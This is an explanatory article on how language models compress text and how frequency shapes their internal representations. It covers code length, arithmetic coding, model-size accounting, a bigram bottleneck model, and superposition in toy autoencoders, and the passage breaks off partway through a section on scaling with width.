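# How language models compress frequent linguistic patterns, and whether compression explains their competence

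## What does it mean to say that a language model compresses language?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To train one, engineers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually follow. Researchers often say that a model trained this way has compressed its training text, or compressed language itself. This is literally true in one sense, which a few lines of arithmetic can prove. Researchers also use "compression" for three other things that may happen inside a model, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether any of them do.

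### Tokens, hidden states and features

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list that engineers draw up before training. A common method for making the list, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. The list for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that these tokens average 4.79 characters on English web pages.

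The model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This step is called next-token prediction. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. Each of the model's layers recomputes the hidden states and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" has different numbers after "river" than after "savings". Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token by comparing the last token's hidden state with a list of numbers stored for each candidate, then converts the scores into probabilities.

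A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the current word being plural or the text being in French. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and a single dot product is enough to measure this strength.

The features that matter here are linguistic. They include words, inflections such as the "-ed" of "walked", phrases such as "in spite of", and grammatical categories such as noun or past tense. They also include constructions, which are patterns with open slots, such as "the more you ..., the more you ...". These features overlap in every sentence, so whether something is frequent depends on which feature we count. For example, the word "defenestrated" is very rare, but the past tense it carries is very common.

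### From prediction to bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the same model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the limit for an item with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 takes 10, because ten yes-or-no answers are just enough to single out one of 1,024 equally likely options.

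For a whole text the probabilities multiply, and so the code lengths add. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1024 have a joint probability of 1/8192 and cost 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 bits. In general:

code length of a text = − Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

The loss that a language model is trained to reduce is this same sum divided by the number of tokens, which is the average number of bits per token. (Most software uses natural logarithms, so one divides its figure by 0.693 to get bits.) Compression needs no separate step, because any change to the weights that lowers the loss on a text also shortens the code for that text.

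Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, measured 2.31 bits per token for Llama 2 7B on the 2023 versions of Wikipedia articles. Giving equal odds to all of its roughly 32,000 tokens would take about 15 bits per token. Bits per token can mislead when two models have different tokenisers. Qwen-7B, whose token list is almost five times as long, needed 2.75 bits per token on the same articles, 19% more than Llama. But its tokeniser also split the articles into fewer tokens, so the gap per byte of text is only 3%. Comparisons between models therefore use bits per byte, or the compressed size as a percentage of the raw size. Llama needed 0.603 bits for each 8-bit byte, which is 7.5% of the raw size.

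One practical obstacle remains, since nobody can send 2.31 bits. Arithmetic coding gets round it by encoding the text as a whole. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling is Compression*, illustrate the method with a toy text, AIXI, over a three-letter alphabet:

- Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first letter: A gets 0 to 0.45, I gets 0.45 to 0.75, X gets the rest.
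- The first letter is A, so keep 0 to 0.45 and divide that in the same way, now with the probabilities that apply after an A. The letter I has probability 0.6 here and gets 0.09 to 0.36.
- Carry on to the end of the text. AIXI ends up with the interval from 0.322 to 0.341.
- Send the shortest string of binary digits that pins down a range inside that interval. In this case it is 0101010.

The width of the final interval, 0.019, is the probability of the text, and −log₂ 0.019 is 5.7. The actual code takes 7 bits, compared with 32 for four letters in ordinary storage. Rounding adds at most about 2 bits to the entire text, however long it is, which is negligible for a book. The receiver repeats the same divisions with the same model and recovers each letter by checking which sub-interval contains the number.

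Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. Delétang and colleagues tried it with gzip, a file compressor. They appended each possible next symbol to a text and gave a higher probability to the symbols that lengthened the compressed file least. The text this generated was close to gibberish. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that efficient next-token predictors and efficient order-preserving compressors (those whose codes sort in the same order as the texts they stand for) can be converted into each other, with an average loss of at most 2 bits per complete text. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. If they do, the order-preserving condition is necessary, because some texts can be compressed perfectly by a compressor that doesn't preserve order, yet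 no efficient program can predict them well.

### Word frequency and code length

Some words occur far more often than others, and their frequencies follow a regular pattern. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, holds that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank in the frequency table. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English that Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis assembled in the 1960s, the most common word, "the", occurs 69,971 times. The law therefore predicts 34,986 occurrences for the second word and 23,324 for the third. The actual counts are 36,411 for "of" and 28,852 for "and", about 4% and 24% above the predictions.

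*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) calls the simple form of Zipf's law a remarkably good approximation for many collections of text, and notes that nobody has yet derived it rigorously. The law should produce a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but for tokens the line often breaks into segments with different slopes, according to *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025).

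Under Zipf's law, doubling a word's rank halves its frequency, which adds one bit to its code length. A predictor that uses only word frequencies needs about 3.9 bits to encode "the" and 20 bits to encode a word that occurs once in the Brown Corpus.

A language model uses far more information than a word's overall frequency. Its probabilities depend on the context, so the same word can have a different code length each time it occurs. "Of" takes almost no bits to encode after "in spite", while "the" takes many straight after another "the". Scheibner and colleagues found that the average code length on web pages was still falling after roughly 10,000 characters of preceding text, and that a larger and larger share of tokens became almost certain as the context grew.

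### Counting the model itself

Delétang and colleagues popularized the subject by using Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech in pieces of 2,048 bytes. According to their abstract, the model compressed image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, the standard lossless formats for pictures and sound. The paper's results table gives higher figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% for images and 21.0% for speech, but these are still lower than those for PNG and FLAC.

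None of these percentages includes the model, which the receiver needs to decode the data. If the model's size isn't counted, a program that stores the whole file could "compress" it to nothing. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the data takes up one. Counting the model raises the result for images from 48.0% to 14,048% and the result for speech from 21.0% to 14,021%. Much smaller networks do better on this measure. One with 3.2 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the Wikipedia file, compressed the whole file to 17.7% with its own size included, compared with 32.3% for gzip.

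The result for pictures and sound is also fragile. Delétang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, which compressed images to 53.4% of their raw size and speech to 23.1%. When Li and colleagues ran the same model on BBC photographs and broadcasts, the files grew to 182% and 163% of their raw size. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible byte values would have given 100%, so the model's predictions were worse than uniform guessing. The two teams used different files, which may account for some of the gap. They also presented the bytes to the model differently. Delétang and colleagues converted every byte into an ordinary text character, whereas Li and colleagues used special tokens that tokenisers reserve for raw bytes, which seldom appear in training. This second difference seems the more likely cause, but neither team tested it.

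Results for text are much more consistent, and they keep improving. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 models on material published in July 2026, which the models are unlikely to have trained on. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best average in their main comparison, at 6.00% of raw size, with 3.16% on C++ code and 9.17% on English fiction. They also leave the model's weights out of the compressed size, which is reasonable for ranking predictors but means that the 6.00% doesn't show how much disk space anyone would save.

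There are two ways to account fairly for the size of a model's weights. One is to compress so much text that their size stops mattering. Greene (2026) estimated in *Compression and Intelligence* that even Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by current standards, would need about 2.88 gigabytes of news text before it overtook zstd, a modern relative of gzip. He extrapolated from a one-megabyte sample, so the figure is rough.

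The other way avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender uses its copy to encode the first piece of text, and the receiver uses its copy to decode it. Both then train on that piece in exactly the same way, which keeps the copies identical, before moving on to the next. The length of the whole compressed file is the sum of the losses on each piece when it was encoded, including the high losses early on, when the model still predicts badly.

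The strongest recent result of this sort comes from tufazip, which He (2026) describes as a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) that learns while it compresses. It reduced one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes, or 10.5% of the original size, including the decoder and all the weights it needs to start from. Chinchilla 70B encoded the same file in 8.3% of its size, or 14,008% with the model counted. Tufazip's network has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up three times as much space as the whole package. The package instead contains a smaller, pre-trained starting model compressed to 4.33 megabytes, and the decoder relearns everything else from the text as it unpacks it.

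That is He's own account. The file comes from a public contest, and Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks entries by compressed size plus the size of the decompressor. Its March 2026 table, which predates tufazip, lists gzip at 322,630,796 bytes and the leader, another transformer that learns as it compresses, at 107,261,318. He's result is less than 2% better than the leader's, which makes it easy to believe. Learning during compression is slow. The March leader took nearly three days to compress the file, while gzip took under two minutes. A tenfold reduction that counts the decompressor leaves no room for a hidden copy of the text, so the network must be picking up regularities of English and of Wikipedia's formatting.

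### Four meanings of one word

The compression discussed so far is text compression, which means encoding text in fewer bits by predicting it well. It depends only on a model's output probabilities, so anyone can measure it without looking inside the model. Researchers also use "compression" for three ways a model represents information internally. In superposition, a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions. In lossy compression of the input, a hidden state keeps only the part of the input that helps prediction. In holistic storage, a model represents a phrase such as "in spite of" as a unit instead of composing it from its parts each time.

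None of these senses of compression implies another. A table with the correct next-token probabilities for every possible context would compress text as well as possible, if its own size were not counted, but it would contain no superposition because it would have no hidden states. Text compression is also lossless, meaning the receiver recovers the text exactly, whereas lossy compression of the input discards information. A claim about how a model stores phrases therefore doesn't follow from its bits per byte.

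Frequent words get short codes because the model assigns them high output probabilities. The most common mistake of this kind is to infer from the short codes that these words take up little room inside the model. The hidden state of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers whether the token is "the" or a fragment of a Welsh place name, and the code length does not show how much of that space is used to represent either one.

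If anything, a model with limited width may have good reason to devote more of it to the words with the shortest codes, because training lowers the total loss over all occurrences. With the simple frequency-only code, one "the" in the Brown Corpus takes 3.9 bits, but its 69,971 occurrences together take about 270,000. A word that occurs once takes 20 bits in total. A small improvement on "the" can therefore reduce the total more than predicting the rare word perfectly.

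## Why does a narrow model represent frequent words more accurately than rare ones?

In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) calculated how strongly a limited width favours frequent words. They studied a language model simple enough that linear algebra gives its best possible predictions. The model has more words than dimensions, so "compression" in this section means superposition rather than short codes.

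### A bigram model with a bottleneck

A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word only. Its simplest form is a table with one row per word, which lists how often each word in the vocabulary came next. For a vocabulary of d words, the table has d² entries. Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied this full table in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. Each word has its own row, so storing one word's statistics takes no space from another's.

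Enoch and Dohmatob squeeze the table through a narrow layer:

- Every word gets an embedding, which is a list of N random numbers, with N smaller than d. These numbers never change. They come from the same distribution for every word, so "the" has no head start over a rare word.
- The model multiplies the current word's embedding by a matrix of N × d adjustable numbers. The result is a score for every possible next word.
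- The best matrix is the one that minimises the squared difference between these scores and what actually came next (1 for the word that followed, 0 for all others), averaged over all word pairs in the text.

Squared error replaces code length here. Like code length, it falls as predictions improve, and one can directly calculate the matrix that minimizes it, so unfinished training can't distort the result.

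Since there are more words than dimensions, the embeddings overlap. Any change to the matrix that improves the prediction after one word disturbs the predictions after others, which is called interference. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two words have the same embedding and one is nine times as frequent as the other. The model has to make the same prediction after both, and the best one is a weighted average of 90% of the frequent word's row and 10% of the rare word's. This prediction is off by a tenth of the difference between the two rows after the frequent word and by nine tenths after the rare word, so the squared error is 81 times as large for the rare word.

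### How much of each word's prediction survives

With many words and random overlaps, the compromise follows a simple rule:

share of word k = p_k / (p_k + ν)

Here p_k is the frequency of word k, and ν is the same for every word. Averaged over many draws of the random embeddings, the scores after word k equal its correct row multiplied by this share. For a word with frequency ν, the average scores are therefore half their correct values. In any single draw, interference from other words also adds errors, which cancel only in the average.

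The shares must add up to N, and this requirement fixes ν. The reason is geometric. Fitting the matrix amounts to projecting the full table onto a space of N dimensions, and the shares are the average diagonal entries of that projection, which always sum to the number of dimensions. (The proof sketch in the main text of the paper prints the share with a different normalisation. Only the version in the appendix, which matches the formula above, adds up to N.)

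Dereziński, Liao and colleagues had already derived the same equation in *Precise expressions for random projections* (2020) for another purpose, shrinking a large data matrix by multiplying it by a random one. Their proof covers only small widths, below about 7.5 in the example that follows, but their measurements agreed with the equation well beyond that range.

For a vocabulary of 1,000 words that follows Zipf's law exactly and a width of 100, solving for ν gives the word at rank i a share of roughly 28 / (28 + i). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a width of 200.

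| Rank | Frequency | Share at width 100 | Share at width 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.34% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.134% | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.0134% | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Doubling the model's width barely increases the share for the most common word, where it was already close to the maximum, but nearly doubles it for the 100th most common word.

The bottleneck's overall effect is the sum of the words' missing shares, each weighted by the word's frequency. This sum is 48% of the removable loss, which is the loss that the full table would remove compared with a model that gives every next word a score of zero. The sum also equals N × ν.

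If all words were equally common, the model would represent them equally accurately. Each would keep a share of exactly 0.1, and 90% of the removable loss would remain. The embeddings treat all words alike, so frequent words have an advantage only because they carry more weight in the loss.

That advantage is smaller than it could be. If each of the 100 most frequent words had its own dimension and the other 900 words had none, the model would predict perfectly after the top 100 and learn nothing about the rest. The rest make up 31% of the text, so 31% of the removable loss would remain. With random embeddings, 48% remains, because the top 100 words' shares add up to only 42 of the 100 dimensions and the other 58 go to the 900 rarer words. Those 58 dimensions reduce the rare words' part of the remaining loss only from 31 percentage points to 28, while the shortfall on the top 100 words adds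 20 points.

### Narrow width and too little text

A model can also predict badly after rare words because it has seen them too few times. Training on more text fixes this, but not the errors caused by the model being too narrow.

Enoch and Dohmatob's formula for the excess loss has separate terms for width and sampling. The width term is A × N × ν, where A is the chance that two next words, drawn independently after the same word, are identical. The sampling term is (1 − A) × (S − N) / n, where S is the number of different words in the sample and n is the number of word pairs. They present the sum of the two terms as a fraction of the removable loss, but the terms as printed give the raw excess. Dividing the width term by A gives the 48% above.

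If the next words in the example also follow Zipf's law, A is 0.029. With a million word pairs, the width term is then 0.0141 and the sampling term is 0.0009. With ten million pairs, the sampling term falls to 0.00009 and the width term stays at 0.0141.

Enoch and Dohmatob compare the narrow model with the full table built from the same sample, so the sampling term measures how badly the narrow model reproduces the chance features of that sample, not its error on new text. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed errors on new text for a learner with unlimited memory, which stores the correct answer for every item it has seen and makes mistakes only on items it hasn't. With the same 1,000-word vocabulary, such a learner would fail on about 1.7% of words after reading 10,000 words, and on fewer than one in ten million after reading 100,000. The narrow model would still fail to remove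 48% of the removable loss, however much it read.

### What the Zipf exponent changes

A more general form of Zipf's law makes frequency proportional to 1 / rank^α, where the exponent α sets how steeply frequency falls. The worked example used α = 1. With 1,000 words and a width of 100, the exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Exponent α | Top 100 words' part of the text | Loss left with random embeddings | Loss left if the top 100 words get a dimension each |
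|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 84% | 70% |
| 1 | 69% | 48% | 31% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

A narrow model works well when a few words account for nearly all of the text. Kunstner and Bach describe the case of α above 1 as effectively finite-dimensional, because most of the loss comes from a few of the largest components. In Enoch and Dohmatob's model, the remaining loss in this case shrinks in proportion to 1 / N^(α−1), and adding rarer words to an already large vocabulary hardly changes it. When α is below 1, rare words together make up a large share of the text, and if the vocabulary grows faster than the width, almost all of the removable loss eventually remains.

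An exponent of exactly 1 is the borderline case. For very large vocabularies, the fraction of the loss that remains approaches log(d/N) / log d, so a width N equal to the square root of the vocabulary size d leaves half of the loss. This approximation is crude for small vocabularies. In the worked example, it gives 33%, while the true figure is 48%.

Real text is close to this borderline. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.935 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million words, and 0.944 on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages with about 2.1 billion. Near the borderline, the loss falls slowly as width increases. Doubling the width from 100 to 200 in the example lowers the remaining loss from 48% to 35%, whereas with an exponent of 2 the same doubling would cut the loss by more than half.

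### Does the formula hold on real text?

Enoch and Dohmatob fitted the model at many widths to word pairs from both collections, using subsets with different vocabulary sizes. In their graphs, the measured loss lies close to the predicted curves and reaches zero when the width equals the vocabulary size. They describe the match as excellent but don't quantify the deviations.

The derivation assumes that A is the same for every word, which isn't true of real text. In English, "spite" nearly always comes before "of", while "the" can come before thousands of nouns, so the true values differ widely. The curves apparently hold anyway, which makes the result more impressive than it may look. However, the experiment only tests whether the mathematics describes this particular model when the word frequencies are real, not whether a transformer behaves the same way.

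Enoch and Dohmatob's explanation of one result is also doubtful. On the web text, making the model wider by a constant factor helped less and less when the width grew more slowly than the vocabulary. They attribute this to the limited sample, but their own formula predicts it even with unlimited text. At an exponent of 1, a width of γ × d^β leaves a fraction of about 1 − β in a large vocabulary, so the multiplier γ barely matters.

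### Storing whole associations

*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of memory. Dohmatob worked on both papers, so the agreement isn't fully independent. The earlier paper analyzed how many input-output pairs a model can recall when each input has a single correct output. Inputs and outputs have random embeddings of width N. The model stores a pair by multiplying its two embeddings into an N × N matrix and adding the result to a running total, so all the pairs share one matrix. To recall an answer, it multiplies the input's embedding by this total and picks the output with the highest score, which is either right or wrong.

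Cabannes and colleagues compared several ways of weighting the memories. Storing every pair with equal weight works if the width is at least the number of inputs, but at smaller widths the memory overflows and recall breaks down. Weighting each pair by its frequency avoids this, but gives rare pairs too little weight to be recalled even when there is room for them. The best method stores roughly the N / log N most frequent inputs with equal weight and discards the rest. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no other weighting beats this when the embeddings are random.

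With an exponent of 2, the error under frequency weighting falls as 1 / N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the width. With the cut-off, the error falls as 1 / N, so halving it takes only twice the width.

For exponents above 1, Enoch and Dohmatob's model improves with width at the same rate as this best method, without being given a cut-off. Minimising the squared error produces a soft cut-off at words with frequency near ν. Because the cut-off is soft, the remaining loss is larger by a constant factor. At an exponent of 2, it is about 2.5 times what it would be if the top N words had their own dimensions.

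Both models also waste parameters. A matrix with a width of 1,000 has a million entries, but in the associative memory it holds only on the order of 1,000 / log 1,000 pairs, or about 145. This limit comes from the storage method as well as the random embeddings. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports experiments in which small multilayer networks were trained on inputs with random embeddings, and the number of pairs they could store grew in proportion to their parameters. Width is therefore a poor measure of how much a whole language model can remember, since most of its parameters are in layers that neither of the simpler models has.

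### What the bigram model leaves out

A real language model doesn't output its scores directly. It exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1, a step called the softmax, which loosens the constraint considerably. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026)

 contains a proof that a width of 2 is enough, whatever the vocabulary size, to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision. A narrow model may still be unable to reproduce the whole distribution over next tokens, and *Lost in Backpropagation* also cautions that training may not find a solution merely because one exists. But the steep losses in the worked example belong to a model without a softmax, and one shouldn't read them as estimates for ChatGPT or Claude.

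*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) found that trained models of all sizes learn to predict frequent tokens accurately, but larger models predict rare tokens more accurately than smaller ones. This resembles the table of shares, where doubling the width helped rank 100 far more than rank 1. It is weak evidence for the mechanism, however, because larger models have more layers and parameters as well as more width. The same research found that larger models also use a longer stretch of context when predicting rare tokens.

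The bigram model sees only the previous word, so after "of" it makes the same prediction whether the preceding words were "in spite" or "a cup". It has no grammar either. Its random embeddings place "Monday" no closer to "Tuesday" than to "of", so nothing it learns about one weekday carries over to another. How accurately it represents a word therefore depends only on that word's own frequency. "Defenestrated" would have a share close to zero, and the model couldn't compensate by using what it learned from other past-tense verbs, even though the past tense is very common.

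Training a real model also changes its embeddings, and therefore which words share dimensions. Cabannes and colleagues trained a memory, including its embeddings, on 100 inputs with five possible answers. Training moved inputs with the same answer close together, and the memory recalled all 100 without error in two dimensions. With random embeddings, perfect recall would have required at least 100 dimensions.

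## Do frequent features get their own dimensions or share them?

Compression here again means superposition. When training can adjust the directions of features, which the bigram model's fixed embeddings don't allow, a feature may get its own dimension, share one with another feature, or get none. The arrangement with the lowest loss depends on how often each feature occurs and how often features occur together.

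### A network that rebuilds its own input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in a network small enough to draw, and most later work uses their design. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and 0 means that the feature is absent. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

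h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is an m × n table of adjustable weights. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, so h, the toy counterpart of a hidden state, is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Multiplying by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) takes the dot product of h with each direction, which gives one readout per feature. The bias b adds an adjustable constant to each readout, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The model is an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through a bottleneck.

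Without the ReLU, the best network represents the m most important features and drops the rest. Adding the ReLU makes the outcome depend on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the other three were not represented. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, four features were represented in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five features were represented, and their directions formed a pentagon.

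### Two features and one dimension

The smallest case shows why rarity matters. Suppose two independent features are on (1) with probabilities p1 and p2 and otherwise off (0), and h is a single number. Feature 1 has direction +1, feature 2 has direction −1, and the biases are zero.

| Features on | h | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
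| Only 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When only one feature is on, the other's readout is −1, which the ReLU correctly turns into zero. The network fails only when both features are on, because their directions cancel and it outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is therefore 2·p1·p2.

The alternative is to give feature 1 the whole dimension, drop feature 2 and always output its mean, p2. The expected squared error is then the variance of feature 2, p2(1 − p2).

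If two features are each on in 1% of inputs, having them share a dimension gives an error of 0.0002, while dropping one gives an error of 0.0099, about 50 times as much. If feature 1 is on in 60% of inputs and feature 2 in 10%, sharing gives an error of 0.12 and dropping feature 2 gives 0.09, so feature 1 gets its own dimension.

This comparison covers only these solutions. Training can also change the biases and the lengths of the directions, which can shift the exact boundary. In the second case, slightly positive biases lower the loss for sharing from 0.12 to about 0.108, still above 0.09.

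With the biases at zero, sharing a dimension is better whenever 2·p1 is less than 1 − p2. If feature 2 is rare, feature 1 has to be on in nearly half of all inputs to get its own dimension. That would be very frequent for a word, since even "the" makes up only about 7% of the words in the Brown Corpus. A broad feature such as "this text is in English" could be on often enough to get its own dimension.

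Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) extend the same argument to any width in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They start with a network that gives each of m features its own dimension, then add one more feature that points opposite to an existing one. If features are independent and each is active with a small probability p, the gain from adding the feature is proportional to p and the extra error to p². The gain exceeds the error when p is small enough, so giving each represented feature its own dimension is never the best arrangement for rare, independent features.

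The extra error depends on how often the paired features are on together. If they never are, sharing a dimension adds no error. The current token can't be both "cat" and "of", for example, so the features for these two tokens could point in opposite directions along the same dimension. Each dimension fits only one such pair, so the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B could hold features for only 8,192 of its roughly 32,000 tokens this way. The rest would need directions that overlap in other ways.

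### Fractions of a dimension

Features in superposition don't all get equal space. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's dimensionality as

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the direction of feature i, Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, each corner of a regular pentagon scores 2/5, and a dropped feature scores 0. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, such as 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, instead of varying smoothly. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

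"Toy Models of Superposition" also tests the effect of frequency. The experiment started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each present in 5% of inputs, and then changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from that feature when it became more common, giving it more space, and moved closer when it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the other four formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the rare feature lost its direction.

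Guo and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on a larger scale. They trained networks of many widths on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active in each input. In narrow networks, some features had directions of roughly equal length, while the rest had directions of almost zero length and were in effect missing. All the features were equally frequent, so chance must have determined which ones went missing. As the width increased, fewer features were missing, until every feature had a direction. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so features shared dimensions at every width.

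The width at which the last features appear grows roughly in proportion to E × log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number on at once. For 10,000 features and an average of 50, this expression is about 265, but the actual width also depends on an unspecified constant factor. A model may therefore need far fewer dimensions than features to represent them all, provided that few are on at once.

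When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the networks represented the frequent ones first and the rarest last. Frequent features also occupied more dimensions, by a measure related to D_i, and suffered less interference. The plots of individual directions use an exponent of 0.2, which makes the 1,000th most frequent feature about a quarter as frequent as the first, compared with a thousandth under Zipf's law. Guo and colleagues restrict their conclusions to moderately uneven frequencies, so it isn't clear whether the same results hold for words.

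### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features occur independently, but words don't. A passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than average to mention December. Similar directions work much better for these two words than opposite ones, because each word then raises the other's readout when the other is probably present. Opposite directions would cancel in passages that contain both words. If two features always occur together, a single direction represents both without error.

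In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this effect, which they call constructive interference, on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing prepositions and stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "and"). For every stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared. They then trained Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder on 1.6 million of these lists. This keeps the main advantage of a toy model, that the researchers know exactly what the features are, while using co-occurrences from real English.

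The autoencoder relied heavily on context. The readout for "Christmas" was 0.2 instead of 1 when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the held-out passages containing the word, neighbours such as "December" and "Day" brought the readout closer to 1. A negative bias and the ReLU kept the readout low when similar neighbours appeared without "Christmas".

Rarer words depended even more on their neighbours. "Christmas" is frequent enough to get a positive readout even in an unrelated passage. The network could barely detect "Beatles" by itself, but it recovered more than half of the word's variance in context. Similarly, it could reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, next to other weather terms but not in an unusual context. Sharing can therefore let the network represent a rare word using little capacity where the word usually occurs, but leave it nearly undetectable elsewhere.

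Shared directions can also have a regular layout. For example, January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the learned directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. No month's direction was perpendicular to another's, yet a readout without a ReLU recovered 98% of their variance. Prieto and colleagues also found a circle for the days of the week when they repeated the experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Researchers had already found such circles in real language models, and the standard account, in which interference is only noise, doesn't explain them.

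As Prieto and colleagues widened the autoencoder, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular to each other, while the Roman numerals from I to X still formed an ordered pattern. The two groups of words differ in both frequency and co-occurrence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of frequency.

At a width of 200, scientific words formed separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, even though the network could only partly reconstruct many of them. A rare word's direction can thus place it among related words before the network has enough capacity to tell them apart.

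### Which words can a linear readout recover?

Whether superposition loses information depends partly on how the hidden state is read. The usual score is R², the fraction of a feature's variance that a readout recovers. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, the score approaches 1 with a ReLU, but no linear readout (a weighted sum plus a constant) can score above 1/2 on both. When the features point in opposite directions and each occurs with probability 1%, the ReLU readout scores 0.99 and the linear readout scores 0.5.

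Prieto and colleagues applied this distinction to the words in an autoencoder of width 800, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The remaining 5,405 apparently fell below the threshold with either readout.

Passing the linear test doesn't show that the 522 frequent words had dimensions of their own. The months passed a much stricter linear test while sharing directions. Unequal frequencies can also produce the same result when two features share a dimension as an opposite pair. If one feature is on in 1% of inputs and its partner in 0.1%, the best linear readouts score 0.91 for the frequent feature and 0.09 for the rare one. Only the frequent feature passes, because its partner is seldom on to interfere with it, even though they share the dimension equally and each has a dimensionality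 of 1/2. The result is good evidence that frequent words suffer less from interference, but much weaker evidence that they share dimensions less.

It also doesn't cover the most frequent words, because Prieto and colleagues removed the stop-words. Keeping them might not have helped much. "The" would appear in nearly every stretch of 20 lines, so its variance would be close to zero. The network could predict its presence with little error without giving it a direction, just as it could predict the absence of a very rare word.

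### How the loss falls with width

Sharing dimensions also changes how much a model gains from being wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the toy autoencoder on independent features whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with an adjustable exponent α. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks the weights during training. Positive weight decay eliminated the directions of rare features, while negative weight decay pushed every direction towards length 1, so every feature had a direction.

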